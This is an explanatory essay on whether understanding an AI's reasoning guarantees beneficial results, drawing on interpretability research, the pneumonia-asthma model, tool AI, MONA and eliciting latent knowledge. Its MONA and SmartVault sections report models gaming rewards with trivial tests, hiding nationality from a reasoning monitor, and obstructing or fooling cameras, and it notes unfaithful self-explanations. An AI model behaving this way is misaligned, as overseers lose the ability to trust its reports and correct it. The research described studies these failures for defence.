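# Does understanding how an AI reached its results ensure that the results are beneficial?

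## What it means to understand how an AI reached a result

Developers train most of today's artificial intelligence systems rather than program them. They choose a design and a large body of data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Nobody writes the rules the finished system follows, so even its developers often cannot explain why it gave one answer and not another. Interpretability is the study of how to make these systems' internal workings understandable to people.

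Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope that a person who can see how a system reached a result will be able to tell whether acting on it would do good. A result may be an answer, a prediction, a plan, a piece of code or an action. Its consequences are what happens once somebody uses it, and the result is beneficial if those consequences are good, all things considered, for the people they affect. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept a result.

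Reviewers do not always need to know how an AI reached a result. *Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of software that reads addresses off envelopes. Years of experience show that it works, so there is little to gain from asking why. People need reasons when a good score leaves part of the task unmeasured. For example, a model can help a lender keep defaults low and still discriminate illegally.

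### Two kinds of understanding

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the internal computations that produced a result. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin. It might have memorised the phrase, or it might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

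To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model's computation out of 30 million "features", units of internal activity that often match something a person can name, such as Texas or capital cities. They then traced which features drove which others. The trace showed the two-step route, with a memorised shortcut running alongside it. Because the trace came from a copy, it was only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the original and activated the California ones, and the model then answered Sacramento.

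The swap tested the explanation, which would otherwise have been only a plausible story. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists falsifiability as one feature of a mechanistic explanation, and the swap could have falsified this one. If the Texas step had played no part in the answer, the model would still have answered Austin. However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), working out how the model handled a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

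Process-level understanding is knowledge of the steps of reasoning, planning or calculation that led to a result. Language models often write out such steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. In one of Anthropic's examples, a problem requires the square root of 0.64, and Claude's written steps derive it from the square root of 64. Anyone can check this with school arithmetic and no special instruments, because the square root of 64 is 8 and the square root of 0.64 is therefore 0.8.

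Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, judge written reasoning by its legibility (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). Both properties concern how the output was reached, not whether it is beneficial, so the reasoning behind a burglary plan can be fully legible and complete.

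A model's explanation of how it reached a result can differ from the computation that produced it. When Claude added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the addition, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that actually ran. This one did not, which is reason enough to ask whether any other written reasoning is faithful.

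### A model that anyone can read

A much simpler system than a language model is more useful for testing the hope about oversight, because it removes doubts about faithfulness. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. They trained it on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 more. Each record held 46 facts, including age, other illnesses, blood tests and x-ray findings. About 11% of the patients had died.

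The model is a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one fact about the patient into points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. There are 46 single terms and 10 pairs, so the whole model can be drawn as 56 graphs. Points are measured in log-odds, so a total of about −2.2 means a 10% risk of death, and each further point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk from roughly 10% to at least 23%.

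This readable model was at least as accurate as a random forest, a standard method whose workings are hard to read. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for the random forest, on the usual measure of accuracy, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.

One of the 56 pictures shows that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

What a reviewer notices depends on whether they examine the whole model or single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes studying a model's overall decision logic from studying specific decisions. Caruana and colleagues claim that their method does both. An expert can look through all 56 graphs of their pneumonia model. Their second model, which predicts hospital readmission within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, so they instead presented three patients and listed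 the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had been an inpatient 19 times in the past twelve months.

A list like that explains one result well, but it would be a poor way to find the asthma problem. Because the asthma term lowers the score, it would come near the bottom of any asthmatic's list, below six unremarkable reasons, and the reviewer would see a reassuringly low total. Knowing the whole model, by contrast, reveals the asthma term but not whether a given asthmatic's result is dangerous, since a high fever could still raise that patient's total enough for admission.

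### Why asthma seemed to protect

In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care trained several kinds of model on pneumonia records so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One program produced explicit rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule, and they decided it was probably true of the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so these patients probably went straight into hospital, perhaps into intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to watch their breathing and seek help early. Fast, aggressive treatment had brought their death rate below that of other patients.

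So the model was right about its records, but the plan for using it was dangerous. Patients with low scores were going to be treated at home, and asthmatics treated at home would have lost the care that kept their scores low. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls what such a model estimates risk "under current care". The hospital needed to know the risk if the patient stayed at home. The project had assumed that when the first risk is low the second is low too, which was false for asthmatics.

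The doctors' explanation could not have come from the model. The 46 facts it uses about each patient include whether the patient arrived through the emergency room or from a nursing home, but not whether the patient received intensive care or any other treatment. Even someone who had memorized all 56 pictures would have had to ask a person who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

### From input to value

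The case is easier to take apart as a chain:

input → computation → result → use → consequences → value

For the pneumonia model, the input is 46 facts about a patient, the computation is the sum, and the result is a probability of death. The use is the hospital's policy on whom to admit. The consequences include deaths, recoveries, infections caught on the ward and money spent, and the value is how good or bad those consequences are. Either kind of understanding covers the steps from input to result, but not the use, consequences or value, which depend on people and the world.

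The same model, equally well understood, can be right for one purpose and dangerous for another. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths and set money aside should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics who get their usual care do die less often. A hospital using the model to decide whom to send home should remove that term.

Four questions follow from the chain.

1. Is the account of the process true?
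2. Is the reasoning sound?
3. What will happen if someone uses the result?
4. Would that be good?

For the pneumonia model, the answer to the first question is yes by construction, because the pictures are the model. For opaque systems, someone has to check, and a yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describe 32 models from their predictions alone. The models were trained on data from a stroke trial, and some had planted flaws. The descriptions were accurate, reproducing on average 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. The language model also flagged 601 relationships in the unflawed models as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, against 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Some of the others may be real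 but too weak to show up in about 7,600 patients. Still, an accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned.

Unsound reasoning can still lead to a good result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to mathematics problems often come with invalid written steps, especially when the problems are harder.

The asthma rule shows why the third question should be considered separately. The rule was a sound inference from hospital records to death rates under usual care. But predicting what would happen to asthmatics who were sent home required knowledge of medicine and hospital practice, so a reviewer could answer the first two questions correctly and still get the third wrong.

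The fourth question remains even when the forecast is perfect. The goal of the 1990s project was to reduce admissions and costs while keeping outcomes at least as good as before. Caruana and colleagues add that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so home treatment can be safer for low-risk patients. Someone who knew exactly how many deaths a policy would lead to and how much money it would save would still have to decide whether the exchange was acceptable, and studying the model would not help them decide.

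### What the asthma rule proves

People on both sides of the argument can cite this case. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) presents it as a lesson in why one should understand a model before trusting it with important decisions, and the history supports that reading. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on the ranking measure, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The team chose logistic regression anyway. They knew several ways to remove the asthma problem from a neural network, but they worried because they could not see what else it had learned. Their worry was reasonable, since two decades later the readable model showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering risk as well, which the earlier project had missed.

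But people can see a rule without recognising that it is dangerous. In the same model, being under 50 also lowers the risk score, by about a quarter of a point, and nobody proposes to change that, because young patients, unlike those with asthma, would presumably still do well at home. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) treats asthma as a textbook case of confounding, in which a third factor, here the hospital's treatment policy, distorts the link between two others. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same cause and call for further investigation.

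Repairing the model also takes outside judgement. Someone editing it can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the pictures do not show which edit is right or how much the risk should rise. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatics average risk and calls it conservative, because one might argue that their risk should be higher.

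Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule, but this is only because almost everyone already believes that asthma is bad for the lungs. A visible rule can mislead readers who lack the relevant background or don't apply it. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of covid-19 deaths, built on the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, that gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. A likely reason is that the model counted respiratory diseases separately, so some of smoking's harm was counted under the diseases it causes. The model's developers warned against interpreting the number as cause and effect, but policy-makers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

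### The claim in dispute

The hope about oversight has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, a reviewer who understands a true account of how an AI system reached a result can establish from that understanding alone whether using the result would be beneficial. In the weak form, a reviewer with such an account will tell beneficial results from harmful ones more reliably than they would with the result alone.

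One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong form of the claim, and the pneumonia model looks like one. The programmers and the doctors could both see the rule, but only the doctors could explain why it held and what would happen if hospitals acted on it. A defender of the claim can reply that the programmers did not fully understand the rule until they knew about intensive care. This reply saves the claim only by changing what it is about, because the programmers then learned a fact about hospitals, not about how the AI reached its result.

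The weak form is harder to settle because it is a comparison, so no single case decides it. It would fail if the accounts reviewers receive were too often false, or if readable reasoning led reviewers to accept faulty results they would otherwise have questioned.

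## The view that visible reasoning lets people judge the result

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute to donors. The institute worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it pictured as a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a machine to act on the world to pursue goals, so it hoped to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky thought people could more safely build a machine that works out what to do, shows them its reasoning and leaves the decision to them.

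### A system that only advises

Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and the kind that acts an agent. A tool follows two steps:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some chosen quantity, given a fixed set of data.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well.

An agent takes the same first step and then carries out the action.

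Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. As he described it, the software scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The software isn't trying to maximise anything by getting its route accepted, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky argued that an AGI built the same way could misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that it would show people its reasoning and predictions transparently and have no motive to mislead them.

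He had worked out the design a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In the program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed, the computer predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome against the user's goal and keeps the action with the best score. A final function reports that action, breaks the plan into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions.

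Unlike the pneumonia model, Karnofsky's tool would forecast the consequences and include them in its report, so the user wouldn't have to infer them from the reasoning. The user's judgment would then depend on the forecast. When Karnofsky asked which part of the program was dangerous, Tallinn chose the prediction function, which he later called a rug with all the potential problems swept under it.

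Tallinn feared that a powerful machine might do damage while computing its prediction, for example by taking over more hardware. He also pointed out that somebody could turn the tool into an agent by adding a short program that queries it for the best action and executes it. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only a calculation, and that people routinely estimate what an action would do without performing it. They did not reach agreement, and Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance that the first AGI would be a tool without harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI.

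In the emails, Karnofsky came close to the strong form of the claim. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people check them, but enormously dangerous with a greedy or malicious one, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. So even on his account, the user's values, rather than a clear view of the plan, had to make the plan good.

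By 2012 Karnofsky was claiming only that a tool would be "far more safe" than an agent, which is the weak form. Another part of the same post is hard to reconcile with the strong form. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its machine's goals were safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. A tool appealed to him partly because it would let people run experiments before they gave any machine the power to act.

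Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that explaining a plan to a person is a hard problem with its own dangers. Karnofsky later changed his mind, though for other reasons. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls once guessing that experts were unconcerned about AI risk because of something like the difference between tools and agents. He gave up that guess as he got to know the field.

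His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Two methods had become dominant: deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Together they seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its results, and reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but he had lost confidence that developers could build them. That is different from doubting that a true and readable summary would help. He has since joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) he favours cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might copy.

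### Readable models and better instruments

If ordinary training produces models that nobody can interpret, developers can either choose an interpretable kind of model from the start or build tools for interpreting opaque ones.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to keeping an opaque model and fitting a simpler one to explain it. If the simple model always agreed with the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it agrees 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. A model built to be interpretable, such as the pneumonia model, avoids this problem because the reader sees the rules that produce the result.

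One of Rudin's examples is a short set of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used and that may draw on more than 130 facts about a person.

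Rudin makes the weak claim that readable rules make mistakes and unfairness easier to find and argue about. A defendant can point out that the court has his age wrong, and a legislature can decide that age should not count. But a judge cannot learn from the rules whether detaining a 19-year-old will do more good than harm. Her evidence is also strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and criminal records. Nobody has built a system from a few rules like these that can write software or hold a conversation.

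For language models, this view depends on tools for examining the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the case for them in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He envisions something like a medical scan, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults in a finished model, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would then try to fix the faults and scan again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but Amodei worried that extremely capable systems might arrive first.

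Amodei's evidence includes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This supports the weak form of the view, which is all he asserts, since a tool that finds most problems will still miss some.

The scan also checks for faults in the model, which are only one source of harm. For example, a model with no tendency to lie could still recommend that a hospital send asthmatics home.

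### Judging steps when nobody can measure the outcome

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought wanted human judgement to enter earlier than a scan, which comes after training has shaped how the system plans. Their *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) contrasts outcome-based developers, who adjust the whole system until its final results score well, with process-based developers, who break a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly.

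An outcome-based system for advising a business would learn from which trades, hires and product launches made money. A process-based system would imitate decisions that looked good to a supervisor beforehand, with AI tools helping the supervisor examine them thoroughly.

Ought gives two reasons for preferring the process-based version. First, nobody can wait for the outcome of some of the most important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years. Second, when developers do have a measure of the outcome, it may be easier for a capable enough system to corrupt the measure, for instance by tampering with a sensor, than to do the job.

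People already trust some things because of how they were made. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and deployment plan were well understood. They also describe how a person might find out whether iron supplements would help them. The person defines the question precisely, searches for studies, and keeps randomised trials with a low risk of bias and participants like themselves. The person then combines the remaining studies or, if there are none, relaxes the question and searches again.

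Both examples rely on outcomes that someone else measured. A randomised trial records what happened to people who took iron and to similar people who did not. Engineers understood the telescope's parts partly because they had tested them. So a reviewer can learn about consequences from good steps if some of those steps bring in evidence about consequences. A well-designed process for the pneumonia project would have included asking what happens to asthmatics treated at home, and a reviewer could have noticed if that step was missing.

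Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that if people understood the role of every component, and had good reasons to think each would fulfil it, they might be able to avoid systems that game the measures they are judged by. Their phrase "safety by construction" makes the argument sound less cautious than it is.

They also doubt that developers will choose this approach. Training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve its score on that measure, but its parts then stop meaning anything on their own. In work on images and language, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured ones. Researchers have since trained models in mathematics by judging individual steps, but a step in a business plan is much harder to mark right or wrong.

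### Limiting a system to plans an overseer can foresee

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method developed at Google DeepMind on a similar principle. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The usual remedy, changing the reward, works only if someone notices the bad behaviour. Hacks can be hardest to notice when they are spread over several steps and no single step earns the reward alone.

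Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. In situation sᵢ, it favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

Here r is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because the sum runs to the end of the task, training can reinforce an action whose only use is to make later rewards easier to get.

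MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It removes the sum and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Approval gives the system a direct reason to prepare for later steps, which the immediate reward alone would not. The system can therefore still learn long plans, but their foresight comes from the overseer. The overseer must not wait to see how the action turned out, because later outcomes would then affect the reward. Approval can come from human ratings, a model trained on such ratings, or something as slow as a research project.

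In one experiment that shows the difference, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem well, and another if the program does well on them.

To illustrate what a model would learn under each method, suppose, with made-up numbers, that valid tests earn 1 point and a program that passes them earns another. The model's programs pass thorough tests 40% of the time and trivial tests every time. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits thorough tests with 1.4 points and trivial tests with 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA ignores the later point. If an overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for their future usefulness and trivial tests 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.1, so the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer only has to recognise that thorough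 tests are more useful, and doesn't need to suspect a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the real experiment ten times with each method, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Models given ordinary training earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the models had not written. These models had learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so passing them took almost no work. The models trained with MONA earned lower training rewards but did much better on the separate tests, so choosing between the methods by training reward would have meant choosing the worse one.

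In another experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, so the model could earn more reward by using it, but a monitor checked the model's written notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes in a form the monitor missed and then use it in the decision, while training with MONA did not. After ordinary training, a person relying on the monitor to check the model's reasoning would have believed that nationality played no part.

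The last test used a simple grid in which a program pushes blocks in view of a camera. The designers wanted the program to score with one block. Ordinary training taught it to obstruct the camera and score twice, but training with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that overseers with better foresight produced better behaviour, though even noisy approval could work well. When they let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacks could return. This supports their explanation that MONA works by keeping later outcomes out of the reward.

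The MONA paper proves that, at any step, a system trained with MONA can gain by influencing its current situation, immediate reward or approval, but not by influencing later situations or rewards. An ordinary system can gain by influencing all of them. A MONA system can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA also does not stop a chatbot from flattering its users, since flattery takes only one reply. It removes the reward for learning longer hacks, but does not guarantee that a system will never carry one out.

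A system trained with MONA will not learn good plans that its overseer cannot recognize as good. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move beforehand would probably have scored it low. Go players could accept a move they did not understand because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is less exact, a baffling plan with a high score might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and people often cannot tell which.

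Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between unexpected excellence from AI systems and "the strength of our evidence that the consequences of their actions are beneficial". This is the weak form of the view, since even strong evidence isn't proof. In early 2025 they advised against using their training method, MONA, on the systems that existed then, because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify giving up good plans.

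### What the proposals assume

All these proposals need an accurate account of the process, or at least of the action under review. Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no motive to mislead, but its summary could still be wrong. Rudin ensures that the account is accurate by limiting the kind of model used, and Amodei hopes that instruments will provide an accurate account for other models. With MONA, the overseer can ask the system to explain an action before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step hacks more likely, since the explanation gives the system another way to get undeserved approval.

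Readers also need to know enough to judge the reasoning they see. Breaking a plan into steps makes each step easier to judge, but it can hide a problem in how the steps combine. In the coding experiment, the tests were valid and the program passed them, so a reviewer who checked only those two facts would have found nothing wrong. The reviewer also had to know what good tests for that task would look like.

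Even a knowledgeable reader with a true account of the AI's reasoning can't judge whether a plan is beneficial if nobody can foresee its effects. MONA depends on foresight most directly, because the overseer's forecast becomes part of the reward. If the overseer is wrong about the world, training passes the error on to the system. An overseer who had seen the asthma rule and believed that asthma protects people from pneumonia would have approved of sending asthmatics home, and MONA would have trained the system to do it.

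## The view that people cannot read consequences off the reasoning

MONA needs an overseer with foresight, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will have enough foresight once machines are more capable than them. He first made this argument against Karnofsky's tool, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thinks that even if users had the machine's complete, truthful reasoning, they would often be unable to tell what would happen if they took its advice.

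### True answers that nobody can use

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Suppose its output is that a player must move a pawn or lose the game, and the player asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that a formula rated. Someone who spent one second on each of a billion sequences would need almost 32 years to read them.

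The tree has complete coverage, in Emmons and colleagues' sense, but almost no legibility. A short summary, such as "the pawn blocks an attack", would be easy to follow, but it would leave out the comparisons showing that this move was better than the others, so the player would have to take those on trust.

Yudkowsky also imagines a machine that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold into the shape the machine predicted. AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, now predicts the shapes of many proteins accurately, so a reviewer could compare its prediction with the machine's. But the reviewer would be trusting another program instead of following the reasoning, and a protein with the right shape may still not cure cancer.

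Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen answers like these, designers would require the machine's plans to be understandable. The machine would then choose explanations partly for their effect on the reader. He borrows an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will die soon whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond with suicide, which by its scoring removes the disease at no cost. The patient understands the report, and its prediction of an early death comes true.

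That machine earns its score from accurate predictions that people understand. If designers rewarded good outcomes instead, it could raise its score by telling people falsehoods that led them to those outcomes. If they rewarded happiness, it could do so by persuading people to take drugs. Yudkowsky offers these as possible failures. They are reasons against scoring the explanation, which is the obvious fix for an unreadable report. They don't apply to Karnofsky's program as he wrote it, because its report comes after the choice of action and doesn't affect the score.

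### The argument in general form

The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2022 Yudkowsky set out why he expects AGI to kill everyone if developers continue on their present course, in an essay called *AGI Ruin*. Points 28 to 30 of the essay make an argument about reviewers:

1. A system more capable than people considers options that they would not think of, so they cannot check everything it considered.
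2. Its output acts on a world that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good.
3. A plan that achieves something people cannot already do relies on facts they don't know, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out all its effects.
4. Therefore, if people can foresee every effect of a system's plans in some domain, the system is much weaker than they are in that domain.

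Nobody foresees all the effects of an ordinary human plan either. Doctors don't know everything a common drug will do to a patient, but they still prescribe well most of the time. So these points are evidence against the strong form of the hope about oversight. Yudkowsky's argument defeats the weak form only if the unforeseen effects are also bad fairly often. He expects they will be because he thinks the system may have goals of its own and choose plans that serve those goals while looking good to reviewers. He points out that people could not guarantee the effects of a plan from a hostile human as clever as themselves.

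Point 36 illustrates the missing knowledge with an air conditioner. Somebody in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of one, and perhaps follow how the parts fit together, without understanding why cold air comes out. The drawing does not show that a fluid gives off heat when it condenses and takes up heat when it evaporates, which is why the device works. Yudkowsky's main concern here is the human mind, which people also understand poorly. An AI might influence its reviewers in a way they could not explain even after seeing its whole strategy.

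The programmers in the pneumonia project could ask doctors for the fact about hospitals that they lacked, but the thirteenth-century reader has nobody to ask. The reader could still learn what the air conditioner does by switching it on and feeling the air. Yudkowsky's pessimism depends heavily on the cases in which this kind of test is too dangerous. He writes that people must get a sufficiently powerful system right on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He says that people could probably solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

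Paul Christiano, who has worked on many of the same problems, answered the essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier experiments and failures. Reviewers can likewise learn where their judgement is reliable by comparing their forecasts with what happens when they follow low-stakes plans, though a much more capable system might still surprise them.

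Point 26 is a different claim. Suppose interpretability works and researchers discover that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people. They can refuse to run it, but they still don't know how to build a more capable system without such plans, and a less careful developer may build a more capable system within two years. This is a serious limit on what understanding can achieve. But the example still supports the point about reviewers, because the researchers looked at how the system worked and correctly rejected it.

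### The guarded vault

The thirteenth-century reader would not need to learn any physics if somebody who understood the machine told them honestly whether the room would get colder. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train an AI system to give honest answers like that. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

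Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. People cannot operate the devices well enough, so an AI system does it. Its main part is a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

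Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The system compares many sequences and takes the one with the best-looking video. Reviewers could know exactly how it chose this plan and still not know whether the diamond was there, because the explanation would be the same either way.

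More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they expect a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the sensors. They also think something has already gone wrong if the owners have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The predictor, however, must already have accounted for any tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. This is the latent knowledge of the title. If reviewers could ask whether the video showed what was really in the room, and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked or anything else about the system's thinking. So reviewers need the system's knowledge of the outcome, which a true account of how it chose can leave out.

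### Why an honest answer is hard to train

The obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure what happened. The developers would then hope it stays honest in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training.

The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, and the translator would turn the diamond's coordinates into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares how they would answer when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

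| Predicted video | What will really happen | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond stays | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is gone | No | Yes |

People cannot knowingly include cases like the bottom row in the training data, because they would label those cases wrongly. If they include some by mistake, the human simulator scores better than the honest reporter, because it reproduces the labelers' errors.

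One idea for telling honest reporters from dishonest ones was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible and then describing it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general version of the problem. Suppose somebody asks about a fact Y. They define an answer y as honest if

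Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′

where Pr is probability according to the system's own model of the world, and o is what the system observes. In other words, an honest answer is the system's best guess. In training, though, an evaluator who cannot observe Y has to reward the answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

Proponents of this view give the example of a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The model might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and either method would match all the labels. The two methods would give different answers about code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

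Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible in all circumstances will imitate the evaluator.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely. It also assumes that training does not favour any one system among those that perform equally well. Training that used information about the model's internals might favour the honest one, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability for this purpose. Their result therefore also supports mechanistic understanding, because it shows that good feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty.

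Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests one way to use such understanding. Researchers would first study cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond. For a new plan, they would test whether the same reason explains the video. If it did not, they could investigate or reject the plan without working out its consequences. This would probably raise some false alarms, since the video could show a diamond for a new but harmless reason.

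Even a perfectly honest reporter would tell people only what the system believes, and those beliefs could be mistaken. The vault's owners would also still have to judge whether saving the diamond was worth what the plan did to the robbers.

### Whether checking is as hard as finding

The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that people cannot check plans they could not have found. His 2012 essay contains a counterexample. By his account, computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20. A program that uses this method is much better than its user at solving cubes, but anyone can check a 20-move solution, and see everything it does, by turning the cube.

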